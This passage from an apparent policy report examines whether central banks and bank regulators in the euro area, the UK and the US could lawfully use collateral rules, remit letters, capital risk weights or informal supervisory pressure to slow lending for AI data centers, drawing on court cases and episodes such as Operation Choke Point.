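The reduction, which is at most 5%, depends on how badly the borrower's industry does in the ECB's climate stress test, how exposed the borrower is and how long the debt has until it matures. Suppose a bank could borrow €80 million against a €100 million loan. The largest climate factor would cut this to €76 million. If the bank had to pay half a percentage point more to raise the other €4 million elsewhere, the cost would be €20,000 a year, or 0.02 percentage points on the loan. A bank that didn't need to borrow from the central bank would lose nothing.

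The ECB justified the climate factor as protection against losses on its own lending, so it didn't need the secondary objective. It could justify an "AI factor" in the same way. Its staff could use ordinary financial data to estimate how far the resale price of chips might fall, how heavily a data center depends on one tenant and how many years remain on the debt. The factor would reflect the chance of losing money, not the danger of the models. It also wouldn't cover most American developers' bank loans, because the ECB accepts company loans as collateral only if the borrower is in the euro area.

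### Who should say what the secondary objective means

Van 't Klooster and de Boer argue that the treaty puts the ECB in a paradoxical position. The bank is legally bound to support EU policies, but the treaty doesn't rank them, and the bank has no authority to make economic policy of its own. Ranking the policies itself would amount to making policy, yet the bank would break the law by doing nothing.

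Their solution resembles the one van 't Klooster later proposed with Monnet, in which the EU's political institutions state which aims matter and the ECB decides how to support them. The ECB did something similar in the 2012 program that Gauweiler challenged. It would buy a government's bonds only if that government had agreed to conditions set by the euro area's rescue funds, whereas in an earlier program it had set informal conditions itself. Lawyers at the ECB have also argued that the ECB could defer on priorities to the European Council, the Council of the EU and the European Parliament.

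One objection is that Article 130 of the treaty bars the ECB from taking instructions and politicians from trying to influence its decision-makers. Van 't Klooster and de Boer reply that the treaty already lets politicians attend the ECB's meetings and question its president. They quote Advocate General Jacobs, an adviser to the Court of Justice, who wrote in 2002 that the treaty prohibits only influence that could stop the bank from pursuing price stability effectively. But they accept that no statement of priorities could bind the ECB.

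The European Parliament adopted their approach in a resolution of February 2023, according to the University of Amsterdam's *European Parliament decides to follow approach on ECB* (2023). The most formal way to apply it to AI would be through the broad economic policy guidelines, which national ministers adopt in the Council. If the guidelines made AI safety part of EU economic policy, the ECB would no longer be inventing the goal, and the objection about democratic legitimacy would be much weaker. The bank would still have to decide whether any of its tools could help.

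### How British remit letters work

British ministers can speak to their central bank more directly. The Bank of England Act 1998 and related laws give the Treasury different powers over each of three Bank committees.

| Committee | What the Treasury can decide | What the committee must only consider |
|---|---|---|
| Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates | The inflation target, and what counts as the government's economic policy | How to respond when inflation is off target |
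| Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system | What counts as the government's economic policy | Recommendations on how to pursue financial stability and support that policy |
| Prudential Regulation Committee, which sets rules for banks and insurers | Nothing through the letter | Recommendations on the government's economic policy |

The Monetary Policy Committee and the Financial Policy Committee have a secondary objective to support the government's economic policy. When the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who heads the Treasury, redefines that policy, the committees' legal duty changes. The Treasury must define the policy for the Monetary Policy Committee at least once a year.

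Recommendations are weaker. The Financial Policy Committee can reject one if it gives reasons. The Prudential Regulation Committee must report within a year, and then annually, on what it has done or why it has not acted, according to HM Treasury's *Recommendations for the Prudential Regulation Committee* (2024).

In March 2021 Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, added environmental sustainability and the transition to net zero emissions to the economic policy that the Monetary Policy Committee must support. Mervyn King and the economic historian Robert Skidelsky criticized the change. An elected minister assigned the new goal, so officials can't be accused of giving it to themselves. A better criticism is that Sunak did not say how much weight the goal should have, which left officials to make a political choice.

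The Bank responded by favoring greener companies in its corporate bond purchases from late 2021. In February 2022, with inflation rising, it decided to sell all its corporate bonds, and it finished doing so by mid-2023. The new wording remained in the remit, but the Bank no longer held the bond portfolio it had used to act on that wording.

### What the latest letters ask for

John Healey, the current chancellor, sent new letters on October 28, 2026. He kept the 2% inflation target and promised to respect the Monetary Policy Committee's operational independence, according to Financial News' *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC* (2026). Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England* (2026) records that in March a Treasury minister told Parliament the government had no plans to change the committee's remit. The minister described the government's economic policy as restoring "broad based and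 resilient growth".

In his letter to the Financial Policy Committee, published as HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), Healey wrote that AI would transform the economy and the financial system, and that understanding its risks was "critical to fostering its safe adoption". The risks he mentioned were to financial firms' operations and to markets. He also pressed the committee to finish its changes to bank capital rules quickly, so that the rules would "support, rather than unduly constrain, investment in the UK economy". The economic policy he defined still includes net zero, but it does not include an aim of making AI itself safe.

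The previous year's letter, HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2025), was similar. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, asked the committee to consider the risks to financial stability from widespread use of AI, and also to support a plan for the financial sector that included adopting AI safely. In HM Treasury's *Recommendations for the Prudential Regulation Committee* (November 2024), she had told that committee that growth was the government's "defining mission".

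### Adding AI safety to a remit letter

A chancellor could add AI safety to a remit letter with one sentence, saying that the government's economic policy includes "ensuring that companies develop the most capable AI systems no faster than they can make them safe". The chancellor would send the letter to Parliament, which would not have to vote on it.

This would give the Monetary Policy Committee almost nothing new to do. It would still have to set interest rates to control inflation. If it bought corporate bonds again, it could leave out AI companies, though they could still sell their bonds to other investors.

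The Financial Policy Committee has more suitable tools. It can raise capital requirements for a few kinds of lending, such as loans on commercial property, which might include some data centers. Parliament would have to approve an order extending this power to loans to AI developers. Without that order, the committee could still recommend a higher risk weight for those loans to the Prudential Regulation Authority, which could refuse if it explained why.

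Mortgages offer a precedent for using this committee's powers to support a government policy. In 2025 it gave lenders more freedom to offer large mortgages relative to borrowers' incomes. Healey welcomed this and told it to aim for wider home ownership "without prejudicing financial stability". Reeves had written that the committee can sometimes support one of its objectives largely independently of the other. A committee with an AI safety goal might therefore limit loans to developers even if those loans posed little risk to banks. But the mortgage change loosened a limit the committee had imposed to protect stability. Banning safe loans would be a much bigger step, and a bank could ask a court whether a secondary objective can justify it.

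The 1998 act also does not authorize the committee to do anything that, in the committee's opinion, would significantly damage the financial sector's ability to contribute to economic growth in the medium or long term, and no remit letter can remove this limit. Restricting loans to a few developers might pass this test, since banks could lend the money to others. A broad limit on data center lending would be harder to defend if the committee believed that AI would bring much of the country's future growth.

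The Prudential Regulation Committee would have to consider AI safety and report back, but could lawfully decide to change nothing. Parliament could require more, as it did in 2023 when it passed a law requiring the Prudential Regulation Authority to have regard to the net zero target when making rules. That law has not led the authority to restrict lending to oil companies. If Parliament wanted the authority to restrict AI lending for safety reasons, it would do better to create that power explicitly and specify which developers it covers.

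A remit letter would help most where a regulator already had a financial reason to act. Suppose the Financial Policy Committee could protect banks equally well by raising capital requirements on data center loans or by telling banks to lend less to any single developer. If its remit included AI safety, it could openly choose the option that slowed dangerous development more. Today it would have to treat that effect as irrelevant, or even as harmful to growth.

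The letter might not last, however. Three different chancellors signed the remits of 2023, 2024 and 2026. Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026) reports that the Bank told a parliamentary committee that setting the remit every year is unusual and that many countries review theirs perhaps every five years. Frequent review keeps the policy under democratic control, but a developer whose data center will take three years to build could reasonably expect a new chancellor to drop the sentence before it opens.

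### The same channel can promote AI

British ministers have so far used their influence mainly to encourage AI. In January 2026 the technology secretary and the business secretary asked 19 regulators to publish plans for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on their progress every year (Kendall and Kyle 2026, *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*). Although this was not a remit letter, two of the Bank's deputy governors replied on April 1 about their plans to help enable such innovation (Breeden and Woods 2026).

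On the same day, Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Breeden wrote that the Bank was "proactively promoting the responsible adoption of new technologies". In July the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) called the spread of AI through the financial sector a "strategic imperative". These documents are mostly about banks and insurers using AI, not developers training more powerful models. But firms that use more AI also pay developers more, and developers can spend that money on training.

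A future chancellor could go further and make the financing of data centers part of the government's economic policy. If the Prudential Regulation Authority then halved the risk weight on a data center loan from 100% to 50%, the loan would become 0.28 percentage points cheaper. The increase to 150% described earlier would make it more expensive by the same amount. The authority would still have to be satisfied that banks remained sound. But since 2023 it has also had a secondary objective to support the growth and competitiveness of the British economy, which gives it a better legal argument for helping AI developers borrow than for stopping them.

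## What US courts would allow

In the United States, Congress sets a financial regulator's goals by statute, and no official can widen them by sending the regulator a letter. People or companies harmed by a rule can ask a federal court whether the regulator stayed within those goals, but the judge would not decide whether slowing AI was a good idea. A bank could sue over a rule that made its data center loans more expensive, and an AI developer might be able to as well.

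### How a court reviews a rule

A judge reviewing a rule under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 usually starts with whether a statute authorizes it. An agency has only the powers Congress has given it, so a rule outside those powers is invalid, however sensible it is.

The judge then looks at the agency's reasoning. In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a federal agency had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency thought the rule would achieve little because most carmakers planned to install belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court rejected the decision, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency has to examine the relevant evidence and explain how that evidence led to its decision, and it can't rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to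 consider.

Finally, the judge checks procedure. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite public comment and answer the important objections before it issues the final version. If a court rejects a rule for poor reasoning or procedure, the agency can often correct the mistake and try again, but if the agency lacked authority, it needs a new law.

### What replaced Chevron deference

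For 40 years, a doctrine called Chevron deference could help agencies defend their authority in court. It came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), in which the Supreme Court considered whether a "stationary source" of air pollution meant a whole factory or each piece of equipment inside it. The Court held that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. A regulator could have used the doctrine to argue that "financial stability" is ambiguous and might include protection from an AI catastrophe.

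The Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now have to find the best reading of a statute themselves. They can still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency has held it consistently or knows the subject well, but only as far as it persuades them.

The Court still recognized that Congress sometimes gives an agency a choice, either by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate". The judge then decides how far the agency's discretion extends, and the agency can choose any well-reasoned policy within that limit. For bank capital, supervisors therefore have wide discretion over how much capital is adequate, but judges decide what the capital is supposed to protect against.

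### The major questions doctrine

Judges are especially skeptical when an agency claims an unexpectedly large power. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for a decision of vast economic or political significance.

The Supreme Court first relied on the major questions doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base its limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The EPA had usually taken this to mean cleaner equipment or fuel at each plant. In 2015 it set limits that assumed power companies would switch from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The Court accepted that the word "system" could be read to include such a switch, but it did not believe that Congress would use such vague language to let the EPA decide how the country generates electricity.

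In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt. The education secretary had relied on a power to "waive or modify" the rules of student aid programs during a national emergency. The Court held that this power allowed modest adjustments, not a new program of debt cancellation.

A case about workplace vaccination is a closer parallel to AI. Congress had told the Occupational Safety and Health Administration to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions", and in 2021 the agency required 84 million workers to be vaccinated against COVID-19 or take regular tests. The Court blocked the requirement because the disease was a danger people faced everywhere, not one specific to work. A dangerous AI model would similarly threaten everyone, including banks, so a supervisor could not rely much on the word "safety" in "safety and soundness".

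The Supreme Court returned to the doctrine in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026). A 1977 law lets the president "regulate" imports during an emergency caused by a foreign threat, and President Trump had used it to put tariffs on goods from nearly every country. The Court ruled 6 to 3 that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them. The government had conceded that the SEC can regulate the trading of securities but can't tax it. Likewise, a bank supervisor could not use its power over lending to tax loans to AI developers. A higher capital requirement also makes loans more expensive, but it is not a tax, because the government collects no money from it.

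The six justices in the majority disagreed about the doctrine. Only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion that used it. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to reject the tariffs. Brett Kavanaugh, in a dissent joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

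Ronald Levin, a law professor, argues in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the doctrine may now matter less. Barrett described her version of it as ordinary interpretation, and Roberts gave no sign that he would have decided the case differently without it. But a weaker doctrine would not help a regulator who wanted to slow AI. A domestic bank rule would not qualify for Kavanaugh's foreign affairs exception, and the three liberal justices have shown that they can reject a broad claim of power without using the doctrine.

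Roberts, joined by Gorsuch and Barrett, also said that a law about major problems does not delegate every major power that might help to solve them. He was replying to the government's argument that judges should read emergency laws broadly because emergencies are so important. The same reasoning answers an argument that supporters of a wider financial mandate might make, that a law about "financial stability" must cover something as serious as an AI catastrophe.

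Max Sarinsky of New York University concludes in *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources* (Notice & Comment) that at least five justices think the major questions doctrine applies only if the power an agency claims is new, would transform the agency's role and has great economic and political significance.

### A 250% risk weight based on losses

Suppose the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC raise the risk weight on loans for AI data centers from 100% to 250%. With an 8% capital requirement, a bank would need $20 million of capital instead of $8 million for a $100 million loan. At the funding costs assumed earlier, this would make the loan 0.84 percentage points more expensive.

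The agencies explain that in a severe downturn, banks would lose 10% of what they lent to AI data centers but only 4% of what they lent to ordinary businesses. (These figures are invented.) A bank with only $8 million of capital behind a $100 million data center loan could not absorb a $10 million loss on it. Because the losses would be two and a half times as high, the agencies require two and a half times as much capital.

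Bank regulators could rely on several statutes. The International Lending Supervision Act of 1983 requires them to make banks maintain adequate capital and to set minimum levels. Since 2010 it has also directed them to try to raise capital requirements when the economy is expanding, which would support acting during a boom. The Federal Deposit Insurance Act lets them set standards for banks' safety and soundness.

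The Dodd-Frank Act adds two powers. Under Section 165, the Fed sets stricter standards, including capital requirements, for the largest banking groups. Section 120 lets FSOC make recommendations about any financial activity that could spread "significant liquidity, credit, or other problems" through the financial system. FSOC must consult the regulators concerned, ask for public comment and consider the cost to long-term economic growth.

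The major questions doctrine probably would not apply. US agencies have set risk weights since the 1980s and have long applied 150% to some risky construction loans and 250% to certain other bank assets, so neither the power nor the size of the weight would be new. The agencies would still be doing ordinary bank supervision. The cost would also be fairly small. If banks held $200 billion of these loans, borrowers would pay about $1.7 billion more a year.

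A 2018 law could cause more trouble because it limits the agencies' power to put higher risk weights on certain commercial construction loans. It protects some projects in which the developer has invested enough of its own money. Some data center loans might qualify, and the agencies would have to exempt them or explain why the law did not apply.

Opponents would probably focus on the agencies' reasoning. AI data centers are too new to have a long record of defaults, so the agencies would have to estimate losses from stress tests and earlier booms, such as the one in telecommunications. Courts allow this if the estimates are reasonable. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court upheld changes to media ownership rules even though the evidence about their effects was sparse.

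A single risk weight for every AI data center would be harder to defend. A building that Microsoft has agreed to rent for 15 years is a much safer investment than one that depends on a heavily indebted neocloud. Since *State Farm*, agencies have had to consider obvious alternatives, and the obvious one here is to vary the weight with the tenant's credit rating and the length of the lease. The agencies would also need to explain why they were tightening rules for data centers while cutting capital requirements in general. If they addressed both issues carefully, courts would probably uphold the loss-based rule.

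A court has already rejected one decision that regulators based on financial stability. In 2014 FSOC placed the insurer MetLife under Fed supervision because it judged that the company's failure could endanger the financial system. A federal judge reversed the decision in 2016 because FSOC had departed from its own published guidance without explanation and had refused to consider what the decision would cost MetLife. A recommendation on data center loans would fall under a different section of the Dodd-Frank Act, but a judge could look for the same mistakes in it.

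### The same risk weight based on AI safety

Now suppose the agencies adopt the same 250% weight for the same loans, but their stated reason is that AI companies are building dangerous systems too quickly and more expensive loans would slow them down.

The 1983 lending act would not support raising capital requirements on data center loans in order to slow AI. It requires banks to have adequate capital, which most naturally means enough to cover their own losses. If banks would lose only 4% on data center loans, 8% capital is as adequate for those loans as for any others. The extra capital would serve to discourage the loans, and the agencies would be using the statute to decide what the economy should build. The EPA made a similar mistake when it used its authority over power plants to reduce the country's use of coal.

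Section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act would help the agencies a little more, because its phrase "other problems" could cover an AI disaster. But judges usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it, and here those words, "liquidity" and "credit", both refer to financial problems.

Section 165 gives the agencies a better argument, because it covers risks from the "ongoing activities" of large financial institutions as well as from their failure. Lending to AI developers is an ongoing activity, and an AI disaster could damage financial stability. But the danger would come from what the borrower did with the money rather than from the bank's finances, and if that were enough, the Fed's authority would have no natural limit.

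The AI safety rule is also much more likely to fail under the major questions doctrine. No bank supervisor has used risk weights to control a technology because of its dangers to the public, and doing so would turn the agencies into technology regulators. The agencies might reply that 0.84 percentage points is too small to be a major question, but they would struggle to explain how the rule makes anyone safer, since it would hardly affect a data center that expects to earn 29% a year. A weight high enough to stop many projects would require much clearer authority from Congress.

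A judge who accepted the agencies' authority could still reject their reasoning because it relied on a factor that Congress did not intend bank supervisors to consider. Taking public comment would not fix that defect. Some evidence about AI's dangers could support a capital rule if the agencies connected it to banks' losses, for example by showing that lawsuits against developers could cause such losses.

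### When loss data is a pretext

Officials who wanted to slow AI might try to avoid these problems by publishing loss data and keeping quiet about safety. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows the risk. Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, wanted to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census and said the Justice Department needed the answers to protect minority voters. Records showed that Ross had wanted the question from the start and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. The Supreme Court held that the law allowed Ross to ask about citizenship and that the evidence could support his decision, but it still ruled against him because the reason he gave seemed contrived.

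Roberts wrote then that judges need not show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". The Court used the same line in *Trump v. Cook* (June 2026) when it explained how judges should review a president's reasons for firing a Fed official, according to a summary printed with the decision.

In an AI case, a court could strike down the rule if emails showed that the agencies chose 250% first and then asked their economists for figures to support it. The rule's design could also suggest that the agencies' aim was to slow AI. If it covered data centers used to train frontier models but exempted equally risky ones that run existing models for customers, a judge would wonder what the difference had to do with repayment.

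But the Court said in the census case that judges can't reject an agency's stated reason just because the agency also had other reasons. Judges also rarely let challengers investigate what officials were thinking. So a supervisor who fears AI can still regulate data center loans if real loss data would justify the same rule without that fear. An advocacy group's hope that the rule would slow AI should not matter much unless officials shared it and had no genuine financial reason.

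### Why capital rules are harder to attack than environmental rules

Bank capital rules have unusually strong legal protection, partly because Congress acted after a regulator lost in court. In 1983 a federal appeals court set aside an OCC order requiring a small Texas bank to hold 7% capital, because there was too little evidence for that number. Congress responded with the 1983 lending act, which lets an agency set the minimum capital level for an individual bank that the agency, "in its discretion, deems to be necessary or appropriate". In 1991 the same appeals court held that judges could not review the FDIC's choice of a capital level for a particular bank. A court might not extend that decision to a nationwide rule, since the case involved an order to one bank. Still, the act gives agencies more explicit discretion than most environmental statutes do.

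The banking agencies also don't have to prove that a rule's benefits exceed its costs. In *Testimony of Jeremy C. Kress* (2024), Kress told a House subcommittee that Congress has imposed no such test on them, and that this makes sense because it is nearly impossible to put a value on a banking crisis that never happens. The agencies only have to meet the general standard of reasoned decision-making, whereas the SEC must consider efficiency, competition and capital formation, and courts have struck down several of its rules for failing to do so properly. Kress was defending a 2023 proposal for higher capital requirements, so he had an interest in describing the legal standard as low. He also testified five months before *Loper Bright*, but that decision left explicit grants of discretion in place.

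These advantages help the loss-based rule much more than the AI safety rule. As Kress explained, capital requirements are meant to make a bank's shareholders bear more of the harm its failure would cause others. Congress gave supervisors wide discretion over how to achieve this, but no authority over harm that a borrower's products might cause.

Banking agencies can lose in court when they go beyond what they usually regulate. In March 2024 a federal judge in Texas blocked new rules under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages banks to serve their local communities. The judge found that the three agencies that issued the rules had probably exceeded their authority by planning to assess banks' lending in places where they had no branches. Regulating AI safety would stretch that authority much further. Banks have also become more willing to sue, and in December 2024 their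 trade groups challenged the way the Fed runs its stress tests.

A capital rule that might have survived a court challenge can still fail politically. Banks lobbied and advertised against the 2023 proposal that Kress defended. The agencies never finished it, and under new leaders they turned to cutting requirements instead.

### Who controls the agencies

Trump's policy is to promote AI, and the president now has strong control over most financial regulators. A February 2025 executive order required independent agencies to send their significant draft rules to the White House for review. It exempted monetary policy, but not the Fed's supervision and regulation of banks. It also barred agency staff from taking a legal position that contradicts the president or the attorney general. The White House could therefore stop a rule on data center loans before the public saw it.

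On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court gave the president a stronger way to enforce this control. In March 2025 Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without claiming she had done anything wrong. A 1914 law allowed a president to remove FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Court had upheld that protection in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, six justices overruled the 1935 decision. They held that writing binding rules and enforcing them are executive powers, and that the president must be able to dismiss the people who use those powers.

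The ruling directly concerned only the FTC, but similar protections at dozens of other agencies now appear to be on "precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. The laws that created the SEC and the FDIC don't explicitly protect their leaders from dismissal, so these agencies would have a weak case for independence. The president could already remove the head of the OCC and the Treasury secretary, who chairs FSOC. The president could immediately fire leaders of the OCC or the FDIC who tried to restrict AI lending against his wishes.

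The Fed is the exception. In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over accusations of mortgage fraud that she denies. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day as Slaughter's case, five Supreme Court justices let her stay in office while she fights the dismissal. They upheld the law that lets a president remove Fed governors only "for cause", citing a long American tradition of keeping monetary policy away from politicians. The president can try again to fire her after giving her proper notice and a chance to respond.

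A majority of the Fed's seven governors could therefore adopt the loss-based rule for large banking groups under section 165 without fear of dismissal for disagreeing with the president. But if they refused to submit the rule for White House review, the president could call that "cause" for removal. The Court said the threshold for cause is substantial but did not fully define it, so the outcome of such a case is uncertain. Such a conflict is unlikely under Warsh, who has promised to work with the administration on bank regulation.

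The Court also left unclear how far the Fed's protection extends. In a footnote, the majority declined to say that Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy", meaning only loosely connected to it. In dissent, Barrett asked whether all of the Fed's existing regulatory powers were close enough to monetary policy. Jones Day sees important questions about how much executive power the Fed can use while its governors are protected from dismissal at will.

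The usual answer to the mandate objection is that Congress should authorize the policy. If Congress gave the Fed power to restrict lending for AI safety, the authority would be clear, but opponents could argue that the Fed's leaders can't hold such a power while the law protects them from being fired. Congress could avoid that problem by giving the power to an agency under the president's control, though the agency could then act only as long as the president supported it.

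A president who wanted to slow AI could get most financial regulators to cooperate more easily than before. Voters could hold that president responsible, which Roberts treated in *Slaughter* as a main reason for presidential control. This would weaken the complaint that unelected officials were making the decision, but the regulators' statutory powers would stay the same. Trump personally ordered the tariffs in *Learning Resources*, and the Court still struck them down because Congress had not authorized them.

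## Informal pressure on banks and the debanking backlash

A bank supervisor who expected to lose in court over a formal rule could pressure banks privately instead. An examiner might ask a bank why it lends so much to AI developers, and the bank might stop lending to them without any published rule. American supervisors have put this kind of pressure on banks over payday lending and crypto. Both episodes led to accusations of debanking, the closing or refusing of accounts for a lawful customer or industry. The backlash has left supervisors with less power over banks.

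### How supervisors influence lending without a rule

Examiners inspect a bank's loans and controls and give it a confidential rating. A poor rating can delay a merger and raise the bank's deposit insurance premium, so bankers listen to an examiner's remarks even when no law requires them to. Officials call this use of informal pressure "moral suasion." According to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *The FDIC’s Role in Operation Choke Point* (2015), FDIC manuals treated it as sufficient for many problems, with formal orders available if needed. The agency had no formal definition of the term.

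Supervisors have good reasons to raise problems with banks privately. A bank can fix a small problem before it grows, and a public warning about its loans might frighten depositors into withdrawing their money. But a customer who loses an account can't find out whether an official was behind it. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, distinguishes governmental debanking from operational debanking, where no official is involved, and wants to end the confidentiality of bank supervision.

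Informal pressure was easier to apply because examiners could cite reputation risk, the danger that the public will think badly of a bank because of something it does or someone it serves. The OCC made it one of nine categories of risk in a 1995 examination program, alongside credit risk and interest rate risk. An examiner who disliked a customer's business could cite reputation risk without estimating any loss, whereas criticizing a loan on credit grounds requires discussing whether the borrower will repay.

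### Operation Choke Point

In November 2012, lawyers at the Justice Department proposed a campaign against companies that defrauded consumers. Many of these companies collected their money through payment processors, which handle transactions for hundreds or thousands of merchants. The processors needed banks, so the lawyers decided to investigate the banks and called the campaign Operation Choke Point. Between February and August 2013, the department sent 60 subpoenas, 20 of them to banks that the FDIC supervised.

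Many of the subpoenas came with copies of FDIC guidance that gave examples of risky merchants. The FDIC had published a longer list of 30 kinds of business in one of its journals in 2011. The list put Ponzi schemes alongside lawful sellers of guns, tobacco and payday loans (small, expensive loans that borrowers promise to repay from their next paycheck). The FDIC withdrew it in 2014 after press reports and complaints from members of Congress.

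In June 2014 a payday lenders' trade group and one of its members sued the FDIC, the Fed and the OCC. They alleged that the agencies had stretched the meaning of reputation risk and then used it in "a campaign of backroom regulatory pressure", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's 2015 ruling in *Community Financial Services Association of America v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation*. The judge dismissed the claims that the agencies' guidance broke administrative law, because the guidance was not a "final agency action", meaning a completed decision with legal consequences. But the judge let the lenders pursue a claim that the agencies had stigmatized them and deprived them of their bank accounts without due process, JD Supra reported.

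The Justice Department ended Operation Choke Point in August 2017 and promised not to repeat it, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Justice Department Formally Ends ‘Operation Choke Point’* (2017). The lawsuit continued until the lenders settled with the FDIC in May 2019.

People still disagree about what happened in Operation Choke Point. The harshest account of the FDIC's role is the House Oversight Committee's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation’s (FDIC) Involvement in ‘Operation Choke Point’* (2014), written by Republican staff. The FDIC's inspector general then reviewed the agency's dealings with 23 banks and interviewed more than 100 current and former staff.

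| Allegation | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|
| The FDIC helped to run the operation | A few staff talked to the Justice Department. The inspector general called the FDIC's involvement "inconsequential". |
| The FDIC used its list to target banks | The inspector general found no evidence of this, but some bankers thought the list meant they should avoid those merchants. |
| The FDIC pressed banks to drop many lawful industries | The inspector general found pressure over payday lenders, but not over other businesses on the list. |
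| Officials acted on their personal views | Internal emails were hostile to payday lending. The inspector general found no personal agendas, but a shared understanding that the FDIC's leaders disfavored the business. |
| The OCC took part | The OCC denied it, and the lenders dropped it from their lawsuit in 2019. |

The evidence of informal pressure is strong for payday lending. In February 2013 an FDIC regional director wrote to a bank that activities related to payday lending were generally "unacceptable for an insured depository institution". The FDIC acknowledged in its *Statement of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation*, published with the 2019 settlement, that some employees had broken its policies in dealing with payday lenders, and it promised to train its examiners. American Banker's *FDIC still facing heat despite efforts to calm Choke Point waters* reports that Martin Gruenberg,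 who was chairman when the operation began, told Congress that the list had led banks to think they should end relationships, and that he called this a "failure".

The inspector general also described a harsher campaign against loans that people took out while waiting for a tax refund. Three banks refused to stop making them. To gather evidence against one of these banks, the FDIC sent hundreds of examiners to inspect 250 tax preparers in 36 states, all at once and without warning. All three banks had stopped making the loans by April 2012. The inspector general concluded that the FDIC had legal authority to act as it did but criticized its methods, so an agency can harm itself even when it stays within its mandate.

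### Whether the targeted companies lost credit

Even without direct orders, some banks seem to have cut their lending to businesses on the list. *Defunding Controversial Industries* (Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues, 2024) used confidential Fed data on business loans of more than $1 million from banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The data covered 5,670 companies in the affected industries from the second quarter of 2012 to that of 2016. The study compared banks that the operation targeted with other banks, before and after the pressure began. It also compared companies of similar size in the same industry and state, so that a general fall in gun sales, for example, would not distort the result.

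Targeted banks cut the credit they offered these companies by about 5% on average. The cut was almost 10% for companies with less than $250 million in assets and was not significant for larger ones. The chance that a targeted bank would end its relationship with a company in a given quarter rose from 4.8% to 9.3%.

But most of the companies changed banks. They formed new relationships with untargeted banks 74% more often than before, and their total credit, profits and investment did not change significantly. Small companies had to accept shorter loans and pledge collateral more often, and those already deep in debt lost a modest amount of credit overall.

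The study leaves out payday lenders, the businesses under the most pressure. Payday lenders said in their lawsuit that many of them had been unable to replace the banks they lost. The official list of targeted banks is secret, so the researchers relied mainly on an expert report from that lawsuit. They can't say what would have happened if the government had pressed every bank at once, but they cite research finding that coal companies could not fully replace their loans when banks left the industry.

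A supervisor who quietly discouraged a few banks from lending to AI developers should expect a similar result. Pressing every bank might work better, but it would be much harder to keep quiet.

### The crypto pause letters

The FDIC's dispute with the crypto industry involved delay more than open hostility. In 2022 and 2023, the agency sent letters to banks that offered or planned to offer crypto services. Some letters told a bank to pause or not to expand, while others asked for more information. The FDIC's inspector general disclosed in October 2023 that 24 banks had received them. According to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, 25 of the letters became public in January 2025, after a consultant to the crypto exchange Coinbase sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act.

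A month later, the FDIC, under new leadership, released 175 documents about its supervision of crypto. Travis Hill, the acting chairman, said banks had faced repeated requests for information and months of silence, and that "the vast majority of banks simply stopped trying" (Reg Report, *FDIC changes direction on crypto*, 2025). Hill had criticized the policy before taking over, but the letters confirm that the FDIC asked banks to pause. In March 2025 the agency told banks they could enter the crypto business without its prior approval, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor.

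Crypto companies and their allies in Congress make the broader claim that regulators worked together to cut the whole industry off from banking, an effort they call "Operation Choke Point 2.0". The pause letters are weaker evidence for this, because they concerned services that banks wanted to offer, such as letting customers buy bitcoin. The letters do not show that the FDIC ordered banks to close crypto companies' accounts.

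Supervisors also had a real financial concern. The crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and customers then pulled billions of dollars out of Silvergate, a California bank that served mostly crypto companies. Silvergate announced in March 2023 that it would close. Supervisors could have openly cited this danger and limited how much a bank could depend on one industry's deposits. The FDIC instead left banks waiting for answers, which made a defensible concern look like a secret ban.

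Delay would also be effective against AI companies. A developer that needs a data center this year can't wait nine months while a supervisor asks its bank for more documents, and the developer would have no written refusal to challenge.

### NRA v. Vullo

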